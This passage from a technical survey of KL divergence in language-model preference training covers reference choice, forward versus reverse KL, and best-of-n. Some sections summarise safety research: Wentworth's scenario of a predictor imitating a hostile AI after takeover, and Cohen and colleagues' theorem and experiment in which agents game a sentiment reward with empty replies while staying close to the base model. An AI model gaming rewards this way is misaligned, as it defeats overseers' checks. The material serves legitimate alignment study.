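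| Ackermann and colleagues, summarization win rate | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summarization win rate | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, instruction-following win rate | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, instruction-following win rate | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, instruction-following win rate | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

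Xiong and colleagues suspect that resets helped in mathematics because checking the final answer is more accurate than a reward for general chat, so the policy could safely move further. That can't be the whole explanation, since resets also helped in summarization, where the reward was a learned model. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a weaker fixed penalty could work as well as resets in summarization, as the shared optimum suggests it should, but it did not at any strength they tried. They attribute the difference to the path training takes. When training continues after the reward levels off, the policy settles in a region where small parameter changes barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate.

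*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns against resetting the reference. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the distance from the frozen reference grows and performance on held-out tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It advises developers to keep the original reference, strengthen the penalty or stop earlier, because refreshing the reference "changes what KL means" and weakens the tie to the original model's abilities. Some methods avoid sudden jumps by moving the reference continuously. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exponential moving average of the policy as the reference, which gives recent versions more weight. The KL from this reference measures how far the policy has moved from its recent versions.

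A developer can reset the reference model during training and still measure the total displacement from a saved SFT checkpoint, because resetting the reference and choosing a baseline for measurement are separate decisions.

### Several references at once

Some methods penalize distance from more than one model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use two anchors with different purposes. The SFT model guards against reward hacking, and the current policy keeps each update small. Standard training already limits both distances, but through separate mechanisms, and He and colleagues argue that the overlap between the two permitted regions shrinks as the policy moves away from the SFT model. They instead combine the two as KL penalties with weights α and 1 − α, and show that this equals a single penalty towards a blend of the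 two models:

blend(y) = SFT(y)^α · current(y)^(1−α) / C

Here C makes the probabilities add up to one. The blend changes with the current policy but always includes the SFT model. Repeating the exact update many times leads to the same policy as using a fixed SFT reference with a penalty of αβ, so total drift is limited, unlike under full resets. In tests on helpfulness, a standard method beat the SFT model in 80.9% of comparisons, and the two versions with combined penalties did so in 88.4% and 90.4%.

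*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that, for any number of references, a weighted sum of reverse KLs equals the reverse KL from one blend of this kind plus a constant. Because of this constant, no policy can score zero unless the references agree. When the references are the base and SFT models from the three-response example, weighted equally, the lowest possible average is 0.053 nats. The trained policy p averages 0.363 nats, of which 0.310 is its distance from the blend.

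Because this blend multiplies probabilities, it gives a low probability to any response to which either model assigns a very low one, so it works poorly when the references are meant to represent alternatives. Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, train a vision-language model to answer easy questions directly and reason at length about hard ones. One reference model gives fast answers and another writes slow reasoning. Each assigns very low probability to the other's style, so using either one alone suppresses the other style.

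Lin and colleagues therefore average the two references' probabilities instead of multiplying them. With equal weights, a policy that copies either reference diverges from the average by at most ln 2 (0.69 nats). Using the average as the baseline constrains what the policy writes in each style while barely limiting its choice between styles. Across their four benchmarks, the trained model used slow reasoning on 24.1% of questions.

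### How the reference limits what alignment can reach

Cha and Cho argue that developers have studied how strongly to tie a model to its reference but neglected the choice of reference. They focus on distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Distillation tends to preserve common behaviours and drop rare ones. Many developers distil first and then run preference training on the small model, which also serves as the reference. Cha and Cho recommend running preference training before distillation.

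They argue that if the small model almost never produces some desirable behaviour, training will rarely sample it and so will rarely reinforce it. They also argue that when the behaviour does appear, the KL penalty limits how common it can become. The formula for the penalized target shows how strict this limit can be. In their language-model experiments with reinforcement learning, β was 0.7 and the reward could not exceed 8.46. Under those settings, even if a one-in-a-million response received the maximum reward and every other response received zero, the best policy would give that response a probability of only about 15%.

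They make a similar claim about DPO, that its training signal vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response a very low probability. This is true only later in training. When the policy starts as a copy of its reference, every pair has a weight of one half at first. The weight then shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, which is the problem Yuan, Yu and colleagues describe.

The first experiment used points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution had eight clusters, a broad model covered six of them, and a distilled model covered three or four. Training rewarded points near one chosen cluster. Across 20 random seeds, three training methods and a range of penalties, aligning the broad model before distilling it generally gave higher rewards and put more samples near that cluster than distilling first. With reinforcement learning, extra training didn't make up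 for distilling first.

The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The broad reference was a 360-million-parameter model, and the narrow one was a 135-million-parameter model distilled from it. The reward measured how probable a response was under a third model. With reinforcement learning, aligning before distilling gave higher reward, ended closer to the target and covered more of the original distribution. With DPO, aligning first still gave higher reward and ended closer to the target, but distilling first kept slightly more coverage.

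These results support the recommended order more strongly than they support the explanation. The two procedures differ in the reference, the starting model and the size of the model during alignment, so any of these could have caused the gap. A cleaner test would start from the same small model each time and change only the reference. The language-model target distribution was also concentrated on common text, so it is a weak test of whether training can recover rare behaviour. Cha and Cho acknowledge that they used small models, a noise-free reward and the single prompt "The".

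The argument about the penalty applies to SFT models too, because SFT can also make a behaviour rare. Suppose the base model shows a useful behaviour 1% of the time and SFT reduces that to one in a million. Making the behaviour near-certain moves the model about 13.8 nats from the SFT model but only 4.6 from the base model. Measured from the SFT model, recovering this old ability would look like severe pressure, and a penalty tied to the SFT model would discourage it just as strongly.

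## Measuring from actual human behaviour

The argument for using the pretrained base model as the baseline is that it imitates people, which suggests measuring from people directly. A base model only approximates how people write, so KL(trained || base) combines the effect of later training with the base model's own errors. Suppose people answer a certain question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, the base model says "yes" 60% of the time, and training raises its figure to 90%. KL(trained || human) is then zero, but KL(trained || base) is 0.23 nats, so measuring from the base model makes the correction of an error look like pressure.

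A fixed collection of human responses also gives every model family the same zero point, whereas base models differ in how readily they answer questions. The collection doesn't depend on any developer's pretraining data, and researchers who gather it themselves can keep model-written text out of it.

Safety is another argument for measuring from human behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a "trusted policy", such as randomly chosen people, that has to be trustworthy only in avoiding certain bad outcomes. If those people never take some action, KL(trained || human) is infinite for any policy that sometimes takes it. A finite KL would therefore mean that the trained model never takes that action, and a small KL would mean that actions people rarely take have not become common in the model.

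### How far selection from human behaviour can go

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that imitating people can supply only a limited number of bits of optimization. Suppose a very capable language model estimates that humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. Reaching a future in which humanity survives then takes 5 bits of optimization. Someone might hope to reach one by asking the model to predict what an alignment researcher will publish in 2050, and then using that research today.

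But a good predictor may assign a high probability to an AI takeover by 2050. Its most accurate prediction would then be text that a hostile AI writes in the researcher's name. The developer could specify a world without a takeover. But if the chance of avoiding takeover is one in a million (about 20 bits), most worlds that avoid it do so because of something strange, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and hardly any contain researchers working undisturbed for decades. Wentworth also treats the number of bits as a measure of how far the model must generalize beyond its training data. He still considers imitation the best of the simple proposals, since imitated researchers should do no worse than the real ones.

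A commenter replied that an unlikely condition need not require much optimization from the model. If wet and dry days are equally likely, any particular twenty-day sequence has a probability of about one in a million, yet a model can easily continue a text that begins with one. The commenter suggested exploiting this by specifying plausible weather that changes voter turnout in key districts, so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation win. They conceded that the model might infer from a suspicious pattern that an AI controls the weather.

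KL(trained || human) has the same ambiguity. If people would write all weather records of a certain kind equally often, a policy that always opens with one particular record is 13.9 nats from people. A policy that always carries out a plan people would choose once in a million times is about the same distance away. The reply is right that the number of bits alone doesn't measure danger, but Wentworth's problem remains, because someone who selects for a useful outcome can't choose which unlikely route leads to it.

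### Which people, and which activity

A researcher who measures from human behaviour has to choose whose behaviour to use, in response to which prompts, and in which activity, because the distribution depends on all three. Even a single next word varies a great deal between people. *Learning to vary* (2025) gives an example in which 39 people continued the words "There are now rumblings that". Of the 35 answers listed, "are" appears six times and "can" four times, but eleven words appear only once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next person will give a new word is the share of answers that appear only once, which is about 31% here, while the raw counts would set that chance to zero.

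*Predict the Next Word* (2024) compared distributions of this kind with GPT-2's predictions and found that the model did not reliably reproduce the variation between people. The paper used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and stays finite when a word is missing from the sample. Guessing a word also differs from writing, because a volunteer who sees half a sentence does not have the original writer's message to convey.

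Conduct is different again. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of models predicted people's decisions in games with several rounds. Each pair consisted of a base model and an aligned model, meaning one that had been through later training such as SFT and preference optimization. They gave each model the rules and the history of the game, read off its probabilities for the available decisions, and correlated these with what the person did. After they excluded pairs with unusable predictions, the base model won most comparisons in every type of game:

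| Game | Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may mislead | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models still won about five times as often as aligned models, whether both received plain text or both received the aligned model's chat template.

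The result reversed in simpler settings. Aligned models won 4.1 times as often on single-round games and 2.2 times as often on choices between lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment shifts predictions towards how people ought to act. That improves predictions when people roughly follow theory, but worsens them when people retaliate, return favours or adapt to an opponent.

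The same training can therefore move a model towards people on one task and away from them on another. However, correlation can be perfect even when the KL divergence is not zero, for example if a model's probabilities were always exactly half the human rates. The experiment also tests how models predict people, which can differ from how those models would play. All the participants in the longer games were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, so even this human baseline describes people in one particular situation.

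### What human text allows researchers to estimate

Researchers can collect samples of human text, but they cannot look up how likely a person was to write each one. This affects the two directions of KL differently.

Forward KL, KL(human || model), needs only an average over human text. A model's log loss is the average negative log-probability that it gives to each token of that text. As Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, the loss has two parts:

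log loss = entropy of human text + KL(human || model)

The entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. It is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so it cancels when a researcher compares two models on the same text:

KL(human || trained) − KL(human || base) = log loss of trained − log loss of base

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, made this comparison for Llama 2 and OLMo base models and versions trained with human feedback, using nine collections of text that included encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, news and conversations with assistants. The trained versions had higher perplexity (the exponential of the log loss), even on the conversations, and further training on each collection didn't close the gap. If perplexity rises from 8 to 10, for example, KL(human || trained) is larger than KL(human || base) by ln(10/8),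 or about 0.22 nats per token. This difference doesn't measure either model's distance from people or the KL between the two models.

Measuring an absolute distance requires knowing the entropy itself. One method is to plot log loss against model size and estimate the level at which the loss would stop falling. Henighan and colleagues did this for small images and estimated that level at about 3.1 nats per token. For language, the loss showed no sign of levelling off even in the largest models of the time, so they could not estimate the entropy this way. The method also assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly.

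Later work has lowered the upper bound on the entropy, but the entropy itself is still unknown. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a log loss of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, this is close to Claude Shannon's estimate of one bit per character. But the loss exceeds the entropy by exactly the unknown KL(human || model), so agreement with Shannon's estimate doesn't show that the KL is small.

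Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how a language model's loss changes as it is given more of the preceding text. On ordinary web pages the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though on poetry it seemed to level off. The web results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. Three of the four models they tested agreed closely at long range, but they could share the same errors.

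Reverse KL, KL(trained || human), is harder to estimate because it requires the probability that people would write each of the trained policy's responses. Counting can't provide that probability, because almost no long response appears twice in any collection.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies directly here. If a researcher can compute every probability under the first distribution but has only N samples from the second, no method that works for all distributions can reliably guarantee that the KL is greater than ln N. A million human responses to one prompt could therefore support a lower bound of at most 13.8 nats. A lower bound of 69 nats would require about 10³⁰ responses.

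The proof compares the real human distribution with an altered one, in which a fraction 1/N of responses come from the trained policy. The altered distribution gives each response at least 1/N of the probability that the policy gives it, so the KL from the policy to the altered distribution is at most ln N. But a sample of N responses from the altered distribution has at least a one-in-four chance of containing none from the policy, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample of real human responses. A method that is rarely wrong about the altered distribution therefore can't often report more than ln N for the real one.

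A researcher can get past this limit only by making assumptions about how people write. In practice, that means training a density model, which assigns a probability to any text, including text that nobody in the sample produced. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) notes that model probabilities are especially useful for words that no volunteer guessed. But a density model of human text is a language model, so the researcher is again measuring from something like a base model, and the accuracy of the measurement depends on how well that model represents how people write.

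### How text from base models departs from human text

A model can predict human text well and still write text unlike it. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared language models' log loss on human text with the entropy of the text they generated. The two would be equal if a model matched people exactly. GPT-2's perplexity on human text was 23.7, but the corresponding figure for its own text was 61.2, a gap of about 0.95 nats per token. Three other models had smaller gaps.

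This happens because a model learns to continue human text but has to continue its own when it generates. A small mistake becomes part of the context for the next prediction and makes further mistakes more likely. Braverman and colleagues prove that a small KL(human || model) doesn't prevent this. Even if the KL totals only one nat over a whole text, their worst-case bound on the entropy gap exceeds the maximum entropy of a token, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates the bound and also concludes that a low log loss may give little control over what a model generates.

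Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether the problem goes away in larger models. They had 19 base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to coding problems. They gave each model 128 tokens of a human text and had it generate up to 1,024 tokens, for 5,000 examples from each source. The entropy per token rose as the models' own text went on, while the log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

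Scale helped very little with prose. In the newer families, the error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.13 for articles and stories, and −0.35 for code. In the older families, the error for prose barely shrank. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would require 10¹⁰ times as much data.

Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple theory in which a model goes off course whenever it generates a token that appeared only once in its training data. If the frequency of the word at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of generating such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33 and roughly matches the measurements. Three datasets are too few to confirm the relationship.

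Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the log loss on human text, and in the largest models it left the entropy too low. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours a model's most likely tokens, also lowered the entropy and raised the log loss. The higher log loss means that KL(human || tuned) is larger than KL(human || base), even where the entropy gap is smaller. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained with human feedback. When continuing their own text, these models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models, but on human text they were slightly less certain than base models. Across 100 responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60 on average.

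The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could correct the entropy without raising the log loss, if a model could accurately predict how uncertain each possible continuation would become. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for each candidate token at each step.

These results weaken the case for using the base model as a proxy for people, especially in long responses. Training that stops a model's text from drifting makes it more like human text in that respect, but KL(trained || base) counts this correction as movement away from the base model.

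### Why closeness to an imitator does not guarantee closeness to people

Cohen and colleagues show that penalizing KL(trained || base) doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the people whom the base model imitates. Pretraining reduces KL(human || base) and the penalty limits KL(trained || base), but both can be tiny while KL(trained || human) is infinite. Suppose people never take some action, while the base model and the trained policy each take it 1% of the time. If the relative probabilities of all other actions are the same for all three, KL(human || base) is about 0.01 nats and KL(trained || base) is zero. KL(trained || human) is infinite because the policy assigns positive probability to an action that people never take.

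Their main theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy can exploit this gap. It concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many possible models of a person, weighting each by its prior plausibility and the accuracy of its past predictions. In the theorem, the average includes every computable model, and simpler models start with more weight because each extra bit of program length halves a model's initial weight.

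The same problem arises with any simple event that has never happened before. For every model of the person, the imitator's hypotheses also include a variant that behaves identically until the event occurs and then pursues a near-maximal reward. No past data can distinguish the two. The variant's program is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward, the target level of reward and a search for a policy that reaches it. When the event occurs, the imitator must therefore assign the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). By the same arithmetic as filtering, making that behaviour certain requires a KL(trained || imitator) of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats over the agent's whole remaining life, even if the person would never behave that way.

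More training data barely helps. It makes simple new events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy exists at a low KL, but not that training would find it. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the relevant Δ for them is unknown.

Cohen and colleagues therefore tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with the unmodified base model as the student. They rewarded the agent when the student's replies were positive, as scored by a small sentiment classifier. They capped KL(agent || base) at 10 or 20 nats in total over each 256-token conversation.

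The agents learned to send empty replies when playing the teacher, since the student usually did the same and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Starting this pattern used most of the KL budget, but continuing it used little more, because the base model readily extends a simple pattern. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5-turbo, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%.

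They note that a policy within 10 nats of people could always stay silent only if at least one human teacher in about 22,000 would do the same. They think this is implausible, so KL(agent || human) is probably above 10 nats even though KL(agent || base) is not. This is a judgement, because they had no human teachers to compare. McAllester and Stratos's result implies that guaranteeing a figure above 10 nats from samples alone would take more than 22,000 human conversations. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple behaviour unlike a human's while keeping a small KL divergence from an imitator. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence would be simple whatever the reward was.

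### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose there are two plausible models and two actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Ask for help |
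|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the person | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Second model of the person | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, and the imitator uses the remaining 0.3 to ask the person what to do.

If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. KL(trained || cautious imitator) is then at least as large as KL(trained || human), so a limit on the first also limits the second. Human samples alone can't provide this kind of guarantee. It requires the correct model to be among the candidates from the start, and it holds with high probability if the threshold for keeping a model in the set is low enough.

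The guarantee makes the imitator an awkward zero point. In the example, any policy that always chooses A or B, even an exact copy of the person, has a KL from the imitator of at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. If every action has zero probability under at least one of the plausible models, every policy has an infinite KL and the only option is to ask.

The questions also take up people's time, though they become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time. In their toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three clients and begins with about half a million possible models of the person it imitates. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of those steps.

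Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models. They warn against relying on this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an AI system surpasses people.

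*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can be used with existing models. It picks one of several models at random, draws a response from it, and accepts the response with a probability that depends on how much the models agree. This probability is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the response, divided by the average over all the models, where s is the number of models that the user assumes to be safe. If the method accepts nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models, and the user doesn't need to know which models those are.

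With s set to 1, the method uses the lowest probability, like the cautious imitator. But even harmless language models may overlap so little that the method often gives no answer. Its guarantee is also relative to the models, not to people. If every model readily continues a silent conversation, as Mixtral did, they will agree on a response that hardly any human teacher would give.

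## Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL, KL(reference || trained), is large when the trained model rarely does things that the reference often does. Reverse KL, KL(trained || reference), is large when the trained model often does things that the reference rarely does. If the reference is a language model, a researcher can sample from both models and estimate either direction. If the reference is human text, only forward KL is practical to estimate.

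### The case for reverse KL

People concerned about training usually want to know what the trained model will do, and reverse KL averages over the text that the trained model writes. Suppose training raises the probability of some behaviour from one in a million to one in two and leaves the relative odds of everything else unchanged. Reverse KL is then 6.2 nats. If the behaviour had started at one in a billion, it would be 9.7 nats. Forward KL is 0.69 nats in both cases, because it averages over text from the reference, which almost never produces the behaviour.

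Reverse KL also takes little extra compute to track during reinforcement learning, because the trained policy's responses already exist and the reference model only has to score them.

Another argument for reverse KL is that the usual training objective already uses it as the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory of the mid-2000s, from which researchers adopted it for language models in 2019. When He and colleagues removed the SFT model from their penalty, responses became needlessly long and 8% lacked an end marker. They call their penalties "forward KL", although their formula puts the trained policy first, as reverse KL does. Measuring in the same direction as the penalty expresses the displacement in terms of the developer's chosen trade-off, where each nat lowers the objective by β units of reward.

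### The optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty

The exact solution of the penalized objective is the target distribution from earlier, the reference multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalized. The proof is short. Write p for the trained policy, q for the reference and r for the reward. The objective is

Σ p(y) · [r(y) − β · log(p(y)/q(y))]

Now write the target as t(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(t(y)/q(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

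β · log Z − β · KL(p || t)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals t, so t is the best possible policy.

The solution multiplies the odds between any two responses by exp(difference in their rewards / β). A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability however high its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

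Korbak and colleagues, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), interpret this solution as a Bayesian update. The reference is the prior, and the evidence is an imagined observation that the response is optimal, with likelihood proportional to exp(reward/β). The solution t is the posterior, and training approximates it by reducing KL(trained || posterior). Suppose the reference answers correctly 10% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and β is 0.5. The evidence favours correct answers by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which raises their probability to 45%. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty (large β) gives a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking the observation as absolute truth.

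This reading supports using reverse KL as a measure as well as a penalty. In Bayesian statistics, KL(posterior || prior) is the standard measure of how much an observation changed someone's beliefs. If training reaches its optimum, KL(trained || reference) is the same quantity, with the reward as the observation.

The interpretation depends on treating reward/β as a log-likelihood, and *Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that the standard objective has no such justification. As preference data accumulate, the starting model's influence should fade, so β should shrink towards zero. But at zero the best policy always gives a top-scoring response, which makes it a poor language model, and any positive β keeps pulling the policy towards the starting model. The paper instead assumes that people's preferences reveal the probabilities of an ideal model. Minimizing KL(trained || ideal) then gives nearly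 the same objective, with an extra term that rewards variety.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling gives reverse KL a concrete scale. Rank the reference's responses by reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n draws falls at position u with density n · u^(n−1), which is also the ratio between its probability and the reference's. The average logarithm of that ratio, over the best-of-n responses, is

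KL(best-of-n || reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is 1.84 nats, compared with 2.77 for keeping exactly the top sixteenth of responses. The result doesn't depend on what the reward model scores highly, so selecting the most harmful of 16 responses gives the same divergence as selecting the most helpful.

Many papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that all n draws are different, so the bound becomes loose when the same response is likely to appear more than once. Their example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, and the true KL approaches but never exceeds ln 2, or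 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. At n = 16 it is already more than two and a half times the true KL.

The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is accurate to within 0.0005 nats for n = 16. It works well for long, varied responses but fails for multiple-choice answers.

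An RL-trained policy with a KL of 1.84 nats is about as far from the reference as best-of-16 would be, but it may have gained less. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n beat the reference more often than RL did at the same KL. Best-of-16 can win at most 16 in 17 comparisons against the reference.

### The case for forward KL

Forward KL registers losses that reverse KL misses. Take a reference that gives two answers equally often, and a trained policy that increasingly favours the first:

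| Trained policy | KL(trained \|\| reference) | KL(reference \|\| trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 |
| 1, 0 | 0.69 | infinite |

From the second row to the third, the second answer becomes a thousand times rarer, but reverse KL barely changes. This drop in probability matters if the second answer is needed again, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers it samples.

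Best-of-16 shows the same contrast. For a model whose individual responses are all improbable, the same calculation as before, averaged over the reference's responses, gives KL(reference || best-of-n) = n − 1 − log n. At n = 16 this is 12.2 nats, against 1.84 in the other direction. Half of the reference's responses fall below its median reward, but best-of-16 returns one of them only when all 16 draws fall below the median, which happens on average once in 65,536 attempts.

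Forward KL also puts the reference first, just as the pretraining objective puts the data first. It measures how much higher the trained policy's log loss is than the reference's on text sampled from the reference. A researcher can generate that text once and score every later checkpoint on it, so differences between checkpoints don't come from differences in the sample. Shenfeld and colleagues found forward KL to be the best predictor of forgetting.

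Forward KL is insensitive to new behaviour that occurs at low rates. If 3% of the trained policy's responses do something the reference never does, and the relative odds of its other responses are unchanged, forward KL is only 0.03 nats while reverse KL is infinite. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes a similar problem in pretrained models, whose training leaves some probability on implausible tokens. If those tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one.

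### What a fixed budget permits

Suppose a developer knows only that a divergence is at most K nats and wants to know how common some behaviour could have become. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) decomposes the KL by splitting responses into correct and incorrect, and the same split works for any behaviour and in either direction. The total KL equals the KL between the two models' yes-or-no probabilities of showing the behaviour, plus terms for differences within each group of responses. Those terms are never negative, so the yes-or-no KL is also at most K.

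Let d be the behaviour's probability under the reference and x its probability under the trained policy. For reverse KL, the condition is

x · ln(x/d) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − d)) ≤ K

The left side equals x · ln(1/d), minus the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability x, plus a term that is never negative. That entropy is at most ln 2, so

x ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/d)

If K = 2 and d is one in a million, x is at most 0.19. Solving the original condition numerically lowers this limit to 0.18.

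For forward KL, the condition is

d · ln(d/x) + (1 − d) · ln((1 − d)/(1 − x)) ≤ K

When d is tiny, this reduces to ln(1/(1 − x)) ≤ K, so x can be as high as about 1 − exp(−K), or 0.86 for K = 2. This limit doesn't depend on how rare the behaviour was. So a forward KL of 2 nats is compatible with a one-in-a-million, or even a one-in-a-trillion, behaviour becoming the usual one.

The limits reverse for behaviour that training removes:

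| Change permitted by a budget of 2 nats | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| A one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to | 18% | 86% |
| A one-in-a-thousand behaviour can rise to | 39% | 87% |
| A behaviour seen half of the time can fall to | 0 | 0.46% |
| A behaviour seen 1% of the time can fall to | 0 | practically 0 |

The last row shows that forward KL protects common behaviour much better than uncommon behaviour. Cutting a behaviour's probability from 1% to one in a billion adds only 0.15 nats. Once a reverse-KL limit reaches 13.8 nats, it no longer restricts a behaviour that has a one-in-a-million probability under the baseline, because the policy can show that behaviour every time.

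When the figure is averaged over prompts, the same formulas limit the behaviour's average probability across those prompts, provided d is the behaviour's highest probability under the reference model on any of them. Its probability on a particular prompt could still be much higher.

Reverse KL is clearly the better guarantee against rare and dangerous actions, but forward KL is better against lost abilities, at least those the reference shows often. Computing both also helps to tell whether training added or removed behaviour. A reverse KL of 6.2 nats with a forward KL of 0.69 suggests added behaviour, and the opposite pattern suggests removed behaviour.

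### Swapping the direction of the penalty

Developers can put either divergence in the training objective, and the choice changes the best achievable policy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* derives both solutions for a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for the rest. If the reference is correct with probability q, the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β). Under a forward-KL penalty, the best policy is correct with probability

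[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2

With β at 0.1 and a reference that is correct 1% of the time, the reverse penalty allows 99.5% accuracy and the forward penalty about 90%. If the reference is correct one time in a million, the reverse penalty allows only 2%, while the forward penalty still allows 90%. The budget limits show the same contrast, but here the developer wants the rare behaviour.

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which direction works better. The clearest evidence on keeping old abilities comes from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, which trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means the model kept its earlier ability, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained with no penalty. A chat score of 100 means it gained as much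 as the model with no penalty.

| Model | Mathematics, reverse penalty | Mathematics, forward penalty | Chat, reverse penalty | Chat, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68 | 71 | 85 | 93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 | 73 | 102 | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B | −340 | 45 | 78 | 102 |

The forward penalty preserved more mathematical ability at every model size. The negative score means that the 4-billion-parameter model lost more ability with the reverse penalty than with no penalty. On one of the three mathematics tests, it lost nearly eight times as much.

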